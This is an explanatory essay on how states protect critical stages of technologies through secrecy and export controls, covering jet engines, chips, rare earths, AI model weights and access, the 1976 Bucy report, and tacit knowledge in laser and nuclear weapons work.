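# How states protect the critical stages of a technology through secrecy and export controls

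## Why some stages of a technology are open and others are controlled

States that want to stay ahead in a technology with military uses usually let most of the science and many of the products circulate, but restrict a few steps in between. Their two main instruments are secrecy and export controls. Official secrecy takes the form of classification, in which the state marks information as secret and decides who may see it. Export controls require sellers to get the government's permission before transferring certain goods, software or knowledge to a foreign country or a foreign person. Governments have used one or both on nuclear weapons, jet engines, machine tools, encryption and, since 2022, the advanced chips that train artificial intelligence (AI).

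### The stages of a technology

Most technologies form a chain that runs from basic research through design, production equipment and manufacture to a finished product and its use. The thermodynamics of the jet engine, for example, has been in textbooks for generations. At the other end of the chain, an airline almost anywhere can buy an engine and could physically cut it open.

The hard stage lies between the theory and the finished product. In a modern jet engine, gas leaves the combustion chamber hotter than the melting point of the metal blades it strikes. The blades survive because each one is a single crystal of nickel alloy, with cooling air running through channels inside it and a ceramic coat outside. This design is public. The few capable manufacturers keep the process secret, including how to build the mould, how fast to draw it out of the furnace, which flaws matter, and how to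 raise the share of good blades until production is profitable. A buyer who owns the engine, knows the theory and can measure the blade to a hundredth of a millimetre may still be unable to make one.

A technology described as secret nearly always has only one or two secret stages. In the case of nuclear weapons, undergraduates learn the physics of fission and companies sell power reactors abroad, while governments guard uranium enrichment and bomb design. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, was an exception. It kept an entire undertaking secret for about three years, but it did so in wartime and with a single customer. A peacetime industry needs researchers who publish and customers who buy, so its first and last stages tend to stay open.

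Publication is also hard to reverse, and American export law largely reflects this. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a June 2026 essay in the *Harvard Law Review*, points to an exemption for software already in wide circulation. The unpublished middle stages of a technology are therefore the natural place for controls, as a Pentagon task force under the industrialist J. Fred Bucy argued in 1976.

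### What secrecy, export control and trade secrets each do

Secrecy restricts who may know about a technology, and it applies to a country's own citizens as well as foreigners. A factory running a classified process can therefore employ only people with a security clearance, and its only customers are usually the state and its contractors. Export control restricts only who may receive the technology, so a factory can hire any citizen and sell freely at home, and it can often ship to friendly countries with a routine licence or none. For products with a large civilian market, export control is normally the only one of the two that keeps the business viable.

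Companies protected their methods as trade secrets long before governments took an interest in them. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because the company keeps it secret. Courts will act against someone who steals it, but not against a rival who works out the same method independently or by taking apart a purchased product. The turbine-blade recipe would therefore be hard to get even without export controls.

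Trade secrecy protects much of what a state wants protected, but only while a company earns more by keeping a secret than by selling it. *Technology and East-West Trade* (1979), by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, sets out the argument that companies have every reason to protect their technical lead, and that this should be enough to prevent serious economic loss. The argument is sound, but it covers only economic loss. A company may profit from selling an older process, or from handing over know-how to enter a market, when its government would rather it did neither. *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), by the Congressional Research Service, describes this happening in the chip industry: American joint ventures and research centres in China supported some Chinese advances, and when foreign companies complied with Chinese demands for technology, China pressed for more.

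### The basic legal vocabulary

The United States controls exports of military and dual-use technology through two separate systems. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons, the technical data behind them, and services such as training foreigners to build or repair them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which mainly cover dual-use items, those with both commercial and military uses. For example, a fighter's engine falls under ITAR, while an airliner's falls under the EAR.

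The munitions rules are blunter. The National Academies' 1987 survey, *The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls*, describes a regime in which the State Department had to formally approve every export, foreign buyers needed written consent to resell, and exports to adversaries were prohibited. The offices have since changed names and allies now have some exemptions, but the two systems remain separate.

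Whether the export of a dual-use item needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the purpose. A licence is the government's permission for a particular export or set of exports. A control list describes the items, usually by measured performance. The National Academies counted 240 entries on the American list of 1987, including one for devices that produce electrical pulses above 20 megawatts of peak power. Each entry now has a classification number, such as 3A090 for advanced AI chips. A listed item does not always need a licence. The same machine may go to Canada with almost no paperwork, but to China only after a review that will probably end in refusal.

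Other controls depend on who will receive an item and what they will use it for. An end-use control requires a licence because of what the recipient will do with the goods, typically where the exporter knows or has reason to know it. One example is the November 2026 rule on foreign data centres from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. The Entity List names foreign companies and other parties that cannot receive controlled items without a licence. BIS can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a particular export immediately and without public consultation.

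If a company in Texas shows a controlled process to an engineer who is an Indian citizen without US permanent residence, US law treats that as an export to India, known as a deemed export. The *Harvard Law Review* essay notes that the rule covers source code, the instructions that a programmer writes and can read, but not object code, the version that a computer runs. A foreign colleague may therefore use the program but may not see how it works, much as jet engines are sold abroad while the knowledge of how to make them is withheld.

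### The institutions

American export controls began as a war measure. Before 1940, according to the National Academies, the United States had no legal means of controlling militarily significant exports in peacetime, and Japan's arms industry bought American technology and materials with little hindrance. Congress granted the power for two years, kept renewing it, and in 1949 wrote it into a peacetime statute aimed mainly at the Soviet bloc. That year the United States and its allies also set up CoCom, the Coordinating Committee on Multilateral Export Controls, because Western Europe and Japan were rebuilding industries that could soon sell what the United States refused to. CoCom was not based on a treaty, but by the 1980s its members were Japan and every NATO country except Iceland, and they kept common lists for munitions, nuclear items and dual-use goods. It dissolved in 1994 and was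 succeeded in 1996 by the looser Wassenaar Arrangement. Some forty states, including Russia but not China, agree on Wassenaar's lists by consensus, and each then decides its own licences, whereas a CoCom member could veto another's sale. In the United States, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gave a permanent statutory basis to the EAR, which had relied for years mostly on presidential emergency powers. It also lets the government place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

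### The AI chain, from research to access

Building a current AI model takes published research and a great deal of computing, which is done on specialised chips. Typically, one company designs the chip and another, a foundry, makes it with machines that print circuits using deep or extreme ultraviolet light (DUV and EUV lithography). Data centres hold thousands of these chips. Training on them produces the model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished model, and anyone who has the weights can run it. Most users instead send questions over the internet to a model on the developer's servers.

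The table shows how US law stood in early December 2026. The hardware entries draw on the Congressional Research Service and a guide to the November rule by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026).

| Stage | Open or restricted |
|---|---|
| Published research | Open. Leading companies keep many of their newest methods unpublished. |
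| Chip design | Partly open. Washington required licences for sales of design software to China in spring 2025 and dropped the requirement in July, after China agreed to resume licensing rare-earth magnets. |
| Chipmaking machines | Restricted for China at the advanced end, EUV above all. Much equipment for older chips still sells. |
| Fabrication | Restricted at the advanced end. A foundry must presume that an advanced logic chip from an unapproved designer is a controlled AI chip, unless it can show otherwise. |
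| Finished AI chips | Restricted for China and a number of other countries. BIS has licensed some weaker models for sale in China. |
| Data centres | Restricted where a centre abroad supplies large amounts of computing to companies with headquarters in China. |
| Training | No control of its own. The limits on chips and data centres act on it indirectly. |
| Model weights | No entry on the control list. Developers keep some weights secret and publish others. |
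| Access through a service | Mostly open. Developers choose whom to serve. |

Nearly everything the state restricts here is a physical object or a service that depends on one. From training onwards, most of the protection comes from companies guarding their own property.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) calls model weights the cleanest fit for export control law, since they are the technology itself. In January 2025, the Biden administration added the weights of the most advanced closed models to the export control list. Four months later, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule that created this entry, which formally disappeared in November 2026. Some developers also give their weights away and, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam 2026), then lose control of them.

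Access is the least settled stage. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter to require a licence before any foreign national could use two models from the American developer Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department withdrew the requirement on 30 June, after Anthropic had made the security commitments listed in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026). It is still doubtful whether an answer from a hosted model is an export, because the user never sees the weights and export controls have not traditionally reached software that runs on the seller's own servers. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access.

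### What openness brings and what restriction buys

Open stages move faster because more people work on them, and they contain fewer mistakes because strangers check the work. Cryptographers publish their ciphers for this reason. The US government chose its standard cipher, AES, through a public contest that began in 1997, in which rival teams tried to break one another's entries. Only the keys are secret. Restriction removes some of the people who would check the work. The June letter covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and Rozenshtein points out that a control on weights alone could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the flaws that worried the government. He also expects such a control to make foreign talent much harder to recruit over time.

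Lost sales are the more familiar cost of export controls, and their size varies enormously. In 1978 trade with the communist countries made up 4.1 per cent of US foreign trade, and the Office of Technology Assessment found that those countries' shortage of hard currency limited it more than export controls did. Strict controls therefore cost the United States little. They cost more with AI chips, and Nvidia, the leading American designer, has repeatedly built versions for the Chinese market that fell just under the limits in force at the time. According to the Congressional Research Service, looser rules before 2018 earned American chip companies revenue but also helped China develop some competitive capabilities.

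Restricting a technology gives a state time. The 1979 study describes a middle position between those who wanted more trade with the Soviet bloc and those who wanted to deny it whatever they could. On this view, a control works if it delays a rival or makes the technology harder or more expensive to get. It cannot do more, because a state that wants something badly enough will find another supplier or develop it at home. This seems the right standard. A delay is useful only if the state that imposes it keeps advancing, and it may matter a great deal in a field that changes quickly and very little in one that has stopped changing. The standard also explains why states control particular stages. A stage is worth restricting if a rival would need years to catch up and the state would lose few customers and few useful colleagues by closing it.

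## Dividing a technology into stages and choosing which to protect

Officials protecting a technology first list its stages and ask which ones a rival needs and cannot easily supply for itself. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, published what is still the clearest explanation of how to do this in *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), usually known as the Bucy report. Bucy chaired the task force and was then an executive vice president at the semiconductor maker Texas Instruments.

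The task force had four groups, covering airframes, jet engines, instruments and solid-state devices (mainly semiconductors). Each group studied its industry in the United States, Europe and East Asia, estimated what the communist countries could do, reviewed how technology was reaching them and picked out the elements that mattered most. Most members were executives or engineers in these industries. Gordon Moore of Intel sat on the semiconductor group, for example, and a General Electric vice president chaired the one on engines. They knew their subject, but they also had a commercial interest in recommending that the government worry less about product sales, since their companies sold advanced products.

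### Know-how, equipment and products

All four groups looked at the whole chain, from basic research to the maintenance of finished products, and concluded that detailed knowledge of how to design and make things adds more to a country's military strength than research findings or finished goods do. A country that learns to make radars, instead of just buying one, can produce more of them and improve them, and the seller cannot take the knowledge back.

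The task force wanted the government to concentrate on three kinds of export. The first was a full package of design and manufacturing know-how, with enough teaching for the buyer to produce a whole range of products. The second was equipment for making, inspecting or testing strategic goods. For a country with a working industry, such equipment may be the only quick way to make a product in quantity, although it conveys no design knowledge. The third was complex products, such as computers and jet engines, sold with extensive instructions for operating, applying or maintaining them. Those instructions contain some design and manufacturing knowledge, though it is usually a few years old.

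The task force singled out "keystone equipment", meaning a machine that completes a production line and lets the factory use it fully. If a line needs twenty machines and nineteen are general-purpose tools, withholding the twentieth holds up the whole line. One possible example is a set of precision grinders that the American firm Bryant sold to the Soviet Union in 1972. The Office of Technology Assessment recorded an allegation that the grinders enabled Soviet factories to make the bearings for guiding multiple-warhead missiles sooner than they otherwise could have. The most advanced lithography machines are keystone equipment in chipmaking today.

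Governments had often allowed sensitive exports on the buyer's promise to use them for civilian purposes. The task force thought such promises useless for know-how and unreliable for manufacturing equipment, and the Kama River truck plant supports this view. The Soviet Union built it over about seven years with more than $1.5 billion worth of American and West European equipment and technology. A CIA paper reprinted in the Congressional Research Service's *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues* (1982) reported that Soviet forces in Afghanistan were using the plant's trucks. The American company that supplied the plant's computer regularly sent Washington voluminous printouts showing how the plant used it, but the Office of Technology Assessment suspected that officials at most spot-checked them.

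### How technology moves from one country to another

The Defense Science Board ranked 17 ways of transferring technology by effectiveness. The table lists them in the Board's order, grouped by the four industries' ratings.

| Rating | Ways of transferring technology, most effective first |
|---|---|
| Highest in all four industries | Turnkey factories, which the seller builds and hands over ready to run; licences with extensive teaching; joint ventures; technical exchanges with continuing contact |
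| Mixed or intermediate | Training in high-technology fields; processing equipment with know-how; engineering documents and technical data; consulting; licences with know-how; documented proposals; processing equipment without know-how; commercial visits |
| Lowest in all four industries | Licences without know-how; products without maintenance and operating data; undocumented proposals; commercial literature; trade exhibits |

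The levels are ordered by how active the seller is. In an effective transfer, the buyer asks for specific information, tries it out, runs into new problems and asks again, usually for several years. The buyer also needs a clear goal, money, competent people and an industry that can provide parts and instruments. What a contract is called shows little about any of this. Licences appear at three different levels because a patent licence by itself grants only the right to make something, while a licence that includes teaching may convey nearly everything the seller knows.

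The task force called its own ranking arbitrary and warned against treating it as a measurement. Soviet experience supports the ranking only in part. The Office of Technology Assessment cited testimony that the Western-built Volga car plant had not revolutionised the Soviet motor industry, and that the Soviets were negotiating with Western firms to modernise other car plants. In most industries that had received a lot of Western technology, the gap with the West had hardly narrowed in 15 years, possibly because buying technology had replaced developing it. The military sector may have done better, since it got the best people and equipment. But the record suggests that buyers of a turnkey factory gain current methods more reliably than the ability to improve on them, whereas the task force had expected them to gain both.

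Product sales rank low because the task force believed that taking a product apart rarely reveals how its maker currently designs and builds it. The turbine blade is an example. The task force therefore advised officials to judge a finished product by what its owner can do with it, not by what the owner might learn from it.

In a famous exception, the Soviet Union copied an entire American bomber, the B-29, after the Second World War and produced it as the Tu-4, according to the CIA paper in the Congressional Research Service collection. But the Soviet aircraft industry was already large and had built an American transport plane, the DC-3, under licence. Copying seems to work best for a country that could nearly make the product itself. A product also shows which approach works, and the task force conceded that this helps a rival spend its development money well.

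### Lead time, small steps and jumps

The Defense Science Board saw the purpose of export controls as preserving lead time. Estimating lead time requires knowing what the receiving country's factories can make now and how fast they are improving. Diagrams in the board's report plot a country's capability against time or experience and show three possible slopes. Capability rises fastest in a country with a reasonable industrial base whose engineers receive active teaching from abroad. It rises more slowly in a similar country that does its own research without imported technology, and most slowly in one with little industry and little research.

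In a hypothetical example, the United States has a technological level of 100 and a rival has 70. If the rival gains 6 points a year unaided, it will reach today's American level in five years. If American companies teach it and it gains 15 points a year, it will take two years, so the teaching shortens the American lead by three years. A country that gains only 3 points a year unaided would need ten years, and in theory the same teaching would shorten the lead by eight. In practice, a country that slow probably lacks the engineers and suppliers to make use of the teaching.

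The task force also distinguished between evolutionary and revolutionary advances. Evolutionary advances are the small improvements companies make almost continuously as they gain experience. Occasionally someone abandons current practice altogether and capability jumps, which is a revolutionary advance. Suppose a new method raises the United States' capability from 100 to 160. The rival, still gaining 6 points a year from 70, would need 15 years to catch up, and might never do so because the old method may not be able to reach 160.

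The task force concluded from this that the government should refuse to export a technology that would be a jump for the receiving country, but may consider releasing one that would be only a small step. Jumps are easier to guard, since few people understand them at first and the companies that make them know their value. Some also draw on an unfamiliar field in which a rival would first have to gain experience. Small steps spread regardless of what the government does. The leading country has to work out each one itself, while the follower benefits from its own efforts and from whatever has spread in the meantime.

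When both countries are developing a technology along the same path, officials have to decide when to release it. They can wait until the gap has shrunk so far that the receiver gains little. If they release several years of accumulated improvements at once, the receiver in effect makes one large advance. The size of the advance therefore depends on the receiver. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that a technology that is obsolete in the West could still make a real difference to Soviet or Chinese forces.

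The rule is hard to apply. The task force itself said that revolutionary advances are unpredictable, and officials may not recognise one until companies are already selling it. Officials also need to know how good the rival's factories are, which the rival tries to hide. The task force therefore wanted people currently practising the technology, from industry as well as government, to make the estimate with help from the intelligence agencies.

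### Five questions about an export

For everyday licensing the Defense Science Board proposed five questions:

1. Does the item have a significant military use in itself, judged by its performance?
2. Does it provide a critical manufacturing capability for strategic products or technologies?
3. Does the deal involve active steps to transfer technology?
4. Does it affect technology in a form useful for design or manufacture?
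5. Is the technology changing fast?

Officials would study the exports that scored high and approve most other commercial sales quickly, accepting that something undesirable would occasionally get through. At the time, the Commerce Department received more than 200 licence applications a day, about a tenth of them for communist countries, and seemed to examine product sales as closely as transfers of know-how. The task force suggested answering 90 per cent of requests within ten days.

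The five questions don't cover whether the buyer could get the same thing elsewhere, or what would be lost by refusing the sale. The task force treated foreign suppliers as a separate problem, and proposed to solve it by strengthening CoCom and cutting off know-how to any member that let strategic technology through. Both omissions matter when an official has to choose a whole stage to protect rather than judge a single sale, as three industries show.

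**Jet engines.** The engine group placed the critical stage in design and development, because the underlying science and the knowledge of how to use an engine were largely public. Selling an airliner engine with its manuals passes on some older know-how, while a joint development programme passes on current know-how through constant contact, so it scores high on the third and fourth questions. The blade-casting process described earlier belongs to both design and manufacture, because engineers have to work out the cooling channels together with the way to cast them. A strict line between the two stages would split a single body of knowledge.

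Engines do worse on the fifth question because a new one takes many years to develop. Yet the engine industry was the only one of the four in which the task force found that American companies reliably kept their know-how from competitors. It attributed this to the small number of suppliers, the long development cycle and the large investment a new engine requires. A slow-moving technology can evidently stay protected for a long time if few companies hold it. The task force doubted that foreign engine makers were as careful and mentioned a recent incident without naming it. Rolls-Royce had licensed its Spey military engine to China in December 1975, two months before the task force's report appeared.

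In **semiconductors**, the critical stage was manufacturing. Anyone could buy a chip or read about the physics of the transistor, but making chips in quantity with few defects took hard-won experience. A production line sold with training scores high on the second, third and fourth questions, and no industry of the time changed faster. Chip companies also guarded their secrets much less closely than engine makers did. The task force found that in this and the other two industries, some firms repeatedly sold know-how that their competitors regarded as proprietary, in return for cash or exclusive access to a state-controlled market.

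According to the CIA paper in the Congressional Research Service collection, ten years of legal and illegal purchases of Western equipment enabled the Soviet Union to build a military microelectronics industry quickly. Some of the machines went through dummy companies in the West, which reshipped them to hide their destination. State control could add more protection for semiconductors than for engines, because there were more sellers and some were willing to sell to the Soviet Union.

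**Rare earths** are 17 metallic elements, several of which go into the strong permanent magnets found in electric motors and guided weapons. China's controls on them follow much the same logic as the Bucy report. Companies mine the ore in China, the United States, Australia, Myanmar and elsewhere. Separating the elements is harder because they are so alike chemically that a plant has to pass them through long chains of mixing tanks, drawing them apart a little at a time. The chemistry is in textbooks, but running such a plant cheaply and at high purity takes practice. China does most of the world's mining and about nine-tenths of the separation and magnet-making.

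China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports, as revised in December 2023, bans the export of technology for extracting and separating rare earths, producing the metals and alloys, and making several kinds of magnet. In April 2025 China began requiring licences to export seven of the elements and magnets containing them. That October its Ministry of Commerce required licences for technology across the supply chain, including the know-how for assembling, adjusting, repairing and upgrading production lines, and forbade Chinese citizens to give substantial help to rare-earth work abroad without permission. In November 2025, during a truce in its trade dispute with the United States, China suspended the October rules for a year but kept the 2023 ban and the April licence requirements.

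The October rules covered what the task force had called active transfer. An ore shipment scores low on most of the five questions, while an experienced Chinese engineer who gets a foreign separation plant running scores high on the third and fourth, even if nothing else crosses the border.

### A test for choosing a stage

An official comparing stages can use the Bucy report's criteria along with others it left out. Together, these cover whether each stage is necessary, held by few, slow to replace, visible enough to police, and cheap to restrict.

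A stage is necessary if the rival cannot reach the military capability by another route. The Office of Technology Assessment distinguished technology that gives a country a capability it would otherwise lack, technology that makes an existing capability better or cheaper, and technology that only frees resources for military use. The case for control is clearest for the first group. A fertiliser plant belongs to the last, and hardly anyone thought it practical to block such exports.

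To find out whether only a few suppliers hold a stage, the official has to count foreign suppliers as well as domestic ones and determine whether their governments would join the control. The National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) applied this test to university research, accepting restrictions only if the United States was the only source of the information or the other sources were friendly countries with controls as secure as its own.

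The estimate of how long a rival could take to replace the stage should be shortened, because the control itself speeds up replacement. Once a supplier shows that it may refuse to sell, customers will pay for alternatives that were previously too expensive. In 2025 the US Defense Department bought a stake in MP Materials, which runs the main American rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price. The same year, the Australian company Lynas began separating dysprosium, one of the scarcer magnet elements, in Malaysia.

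The important parts of a technology are often hard to monitor. Know-how may be the most valuable thing to protect, but people can pass it on in conversation, whereas a machine has to be shipped. The Defense Science Board worried about Americans who worked as consultants in communist countries and about students from those countries in American laboratories. The people involved might not realise that export law applied to them, and the government might never hear of the transfer. An official may therefore do better to control a keystone machine than the more important knowledge of how to use it.

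The drawbacks of a restriction include lost sales, friction with allies and whatever the other side can withhold in retaliation. The 2025 deal over chip-design software and magnets involved this kind of retaliation.

A stage that is unnecessary or widely available is not worth controlling, however easy it would be to police. Weakness on the other three counts is a matter of degree, and strength elsewhere may outweigh it. Applied to the three industries as they stand now, the test gives roughly these answers:

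| | Jet engine design and development | Advanced chip manufacture | Rare-earth separation and magnet-making |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary? | Yes, for modern combat aircraft | Yes, for the most powerful chips | Mostly; some motors can do without these magnets, at a cost in size or performance |
| Held by few? | Yes, a handful of companies | Yes, fewer still | Mostly in China, though Japan also makes magnets |
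| Slow to replace? | Yes, probably decades | Yes, many years | Less so, given subsidies and guaranteed prices |
| Visible? | Joint programmes are, advice is not | Machines are, know-how much less so | Plants and magnets are, advice is not |
| Cheap to restrict? | Fairly, since finished engines still sell | No, because China is a large market | At first, but the control pays for new competitors |

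Rare-earth ore is immediately ruled out because too many countries have it. Chip manufacture is the most expensive of the three to restrict, but it still qualifies for protection because it meets the first three criteria so well.

### How the critical technologies list grew

A test for choosing what to protect is useful only if it rules out most candidates. When the Pentagon tried to apply the Bucy report, it ruled out too few.

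In August 1977 Defense Secretary Harold Brown issued an interim policy based on the report, and staff began to draw up what became the Militarily Critical Technologies List. The first version, completed in January 1979, named 15 broad fields, including software, telecommunications, computer networks and advanced optics. Expert groups were to find the critical items within each. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the exercise was based on the assumption that the critical technologies would be few and fairly stable, so that the government could forbid their export to communist countries and lift controls on much of the rest. Congress adopted the approach in the Export Administration Act of 1979 (Overly, 1985, *Regulation of Critical Technologies under the Export Administration Act of 1979*). The Pentagon published the list in 1980.

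The Office of Technology Assessment noted in 1979 that people who wanted fewer controls and people who wanted more both welcomed the list, because each group expected it to produce the result they wanted. Sceptics in government and business feared that officials would be reluctant to remove anything, or would define "critical" so broadly that the new lists would be as long as the old ones. Others feared that the list would be too short and leave important items uncontrolled.

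The office itself warned that the list would not solve every problem and thought some case-by-case review would always be necessary. An ally might sell a listed item, and a large enough order of something unlisted might still matter. The office suggested screening every application quickly and looking closer only where something seemed wrong, such as an implausible civilian use, a large amount of training or an unusually large order.

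The definition of "critical" did little to keep the list short. Overly quotes the Pentagon's 1977 definition, which covered unpublished technical data that could make a "significant contribution" to an adversary's military potential. He also cites Maurice Mountain, a Pentagon official who had served on Bucy's task force. Mountain considered a technology critical to national security if the Soviets did not yet have it and the United States did not want them to get it. Nearly any advance meets that description. The experts in each field were also judging their own subject, and omitting something that later proved important would have looked worse than including something harmless.

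The Pentagon also had trouble using the list. In *Integrating the Critical Technologies Approach into the Defense Export Control Process*, a contractor's study from about 1981, Van Atta, Cauley and Gandle found no single document that set out coherently who was responsible for what in the department's export controls. They proposed issuing a new directive and dividing licence reviews differently between the armed services and the Pentagon's export control office.

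In 1982 the Reagan administration proposed expanding the list. That same year the National Academies panel called for a drastic reduction and said officials should remove an item on any of four grounds: its transfer would not soon improve Soviet defences noticeably, it was science behind a slowly evolving technology, it was science behind a dual-use technology and did not concern production processes, or it was a harmless component of a sensitive device. These are good rules, and they put the burden of proof on whoever wants to keep an item.

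The list was the Pentagon's advice on what the Commerce Department should control, and was never itself an export control. *NAS Panel Calls for Reform of US Export Controls*, a news item on a later National Academies study, wrongly stated that American rules forbade the export of everything on the list, which it said contained "virtually every high technology known".

The actual controls were also too broad. For the National Academies' 1987 study *Balancing the National Interest*, consultants examined a sample of 1,618 licence applications. Two-thirds concerned items of so little military importance that a CoCom country could send them to China without asking the other members. Applications for more sensitive items did not take noticeably longer to process, which suggests that officials gave them no more attention. One American customs officer abroad complained of spending most of the time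 "chasing after PCs". The panel also looked at a Pentagon study in which experts had picked out 79 important cases from about 2,000 applications, and concluded that most of the benefit of controls probably came from a narrow range of products and technologies.

The list continued after the Soviet Union collapsed, but in 1996 the Air Force told its staff not to use it because they could not rely on its accuracy. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, explained why in *Defense Technologies* (2006). The experts who revised the list were volunteers, and some took little part. More than a third of the officials who were supposed to check the revisions said they lacked the technical knowledge to do so. A quarter did not review them, and the Pentagon counted their silence as agreement. Nine of the 20 sections had gone ten years without an update,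 although the goal was to revise each section at least every four years.

The Pentagon then doubled the list's budget to $4 million and revised every section at least once. It cut the budget again in 2011 and stopped updating the list. By 2013, when GAO published *Protecting Defense Technologies*, the list had more than 500 data sheets, each describing one type of technology. The officials who ruled on exports did not use it because they found it outdated and too broad. They asked experts they knew instead.

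Bucy's task force had instead asked the Pentagon to track how fast each critical technology was advancing and to decide beforehand which events would lead it to loosen its controls. Under this advice, the Pentagon would have removed items from its list as well as added them. GAO now records its 2013 recommendations as carried out, but it bases this on classified and sensitive information, so the public does not know what became of the list. The Pentagon has since drawn up a separate list of critical programmes and technologies, and GAO's *DOD Critical Technologies* recommended that the Pentagon specify how it would communicate this list to those who need it.

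## Estimating how much protection tacit knowledge gives

The Pentagon's list described each critical technology on a data sheet, but much of what a rival needs is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people and teams hold but haven't written down. Engineers learn it by practice and pass it on by working beside one another.

An official has to estimate how much tacit knowledge a stage requires, because a single leak can give the technology away if the stage requires very little. When a stage requires a great deal, a rival who steals the documents may still need years to use them.

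Michael Polanyi, a chemist in Britain, developed the idea of tacit knowledge in the mid-twentieth century. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (Dennis, 2013) quotes his summary: "we can know more than we can tell." Riding a bicycle is the usual example. Tacit knowledge differs from a secret recipe, which a spy can photograph. Most industrial know-how includes both tacit knowledge and secrets that can be written down, and people inside a company may not know which is which.

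### Copying a laser from published papers

In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a new gas laser, the TEA laser, which it had kept secret for two years. The equipment cost perhaps £500 to £2,000. The Canadians published papers on the laser and received visitors from all over the world. In the summer of 1971 the sociologist Harry Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and interviewed people at each.

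Collins reported in *The TEA Set* (1974) that nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with internal reports to hand. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from someone who already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or a transfer of staff. Even after a visit, the first attempt often failed. Yet a person who had built the simpler version of the laser could build another in a few days.

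One British group made what looked like an exact copy of the laser and gave up when it would not work. Collins later explained in Physics Today's *Q&A* that a common cause of such failures was too long a wire between a large capacitor and the top electrode. People who had seen a working laser built a frame to hold the heavy capacitor close to the electrode, while people with only a circuit diagram put it on the bench. The diagram was correct, but it did not show how long the wire should be.

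Scientists withheld some of the missing knowledge. They answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing, and one told Collins that he had always told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth." Withheld knowledge can leak in a conversation, or when a rival offers somebody a better salary. Knowledge the builders did not realise they had was safer, because a rival could get it only by watching them work, hiring them or discovering it by chance.

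The study covers one device over about eighteen months, and later papers on the device were better. One article gave scale drawings and part numbers, though an American laboratory that set out to follow it began by telephoning the authors to check the tolerances. The Canadians' skill also gave them only limited protection, since a British government laboratory and a French one were no more than six months behind them in building the more advanced version of the laser. Like the Soviet aircraft industry when it copied the B-29, these two laboratories already had most of the necessary skill.

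Replication can take much longer. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) reports that Western physicists did not repeat a Russian measurement of the quality of sapphire crystals until about twenty years after the Russians made it, although they spent only some of those years trying. According to an editorial in *Nature*, one of the tricks was knowing how to grease a thread.

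### The argument about nuclear weapons

The best-known application of the idea to a controlled technology is MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. The two sociologists wanted to know whether the world could ever lose the ability to make nuclear weapons. Their argument has four steps:

1. Designing and producing nuclear weapons takes tacit knowledge as well as physics and written instructions.
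2. Tacit knowledge passes from person to person, mostly by working together.
3. It decays without practice, and disappears if its holders leave no successors.
4. A state that has lost the knowledge would therefore have to reinvent part of the technology, even if it still had all the documents.

The same reasoning applies to a rival that never had the knowledge but has obtained the documents.

Much of the evidence comes from people who had done the work, and MacKenzie reprinted it with the article in *Knowing Machines* (1996). The physicists who planned the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos thought designing the bomb would be the easy part of the Manhattan Project. Their first plan provided for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff was about 3,000, largely because supposedly simple practical matters had turned into research programmes.

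MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of the American weapons laboratories. By then the designers had programs of up to a million lines and the fastest computers in the world to run them on, but they said the programs were approximations and that knowing when to trust them took experience. They considered a prediction pretty good if the actual explosive yield came within 25 per cent of it. A new designer with a relevant physics background needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully competent. One interviewee had tried to put all this knowledge into a classified textbook but failed because the subject was "too dynamic". By one estimate, the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s.

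The factories also depended on judgement. Workers inevitably scratched some parts, and nobody could write a rule for every scratch, so the plants sent reports to the designers. Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, was handling 150 to 200 such reports a month for each weapon system.

Some of the designers were resisting a ban on nuclear tests, which gave them a reason to stress their own importance. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this, but point out that neither colleagues who favoured a ban nor the laboratories' computer specialists denied the role of judgement. A more serious limitation is that nearly all the designers had worked on sophisticated weapons with small margins for error. A cruder weapon may require much less judgement.

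The record of other countries is a partial check on what the designers said. The table gives the dates that MacKenzie and Spinardi compiled.

| Programme | What it had from earlier programmes | Start to first explosion |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Nothing | 1942–1945 |
| Soviet Union | A detailed description of the American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but no contact with other designers | 1945–1949 |
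| Britain | More than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos, and a manual they wrote from memory | 1947–1952 |
| France | Some physicists who had worked on materials, not weapons design | 1955–1960 |
| China | Soviet training and equipment, with little help on the weapon itself | About 1955–1964 |

All four later programmes took longer than the original, although their scientists knew that a bomb was possible. The Soviet and British teams both set out to copy the American bomb. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, said his people still had to do all the same calculations and experiments. The British expected to avoid most of the work done at Los Alamos. Their first plan, in 1944, was for fewer than 400 staff for both reactors and weapons, but by 1952 they had more than 5,000 and had needed to change the design. American officials said that Pakistan received a detailed Chinese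 design and still needed several years to make use of it.

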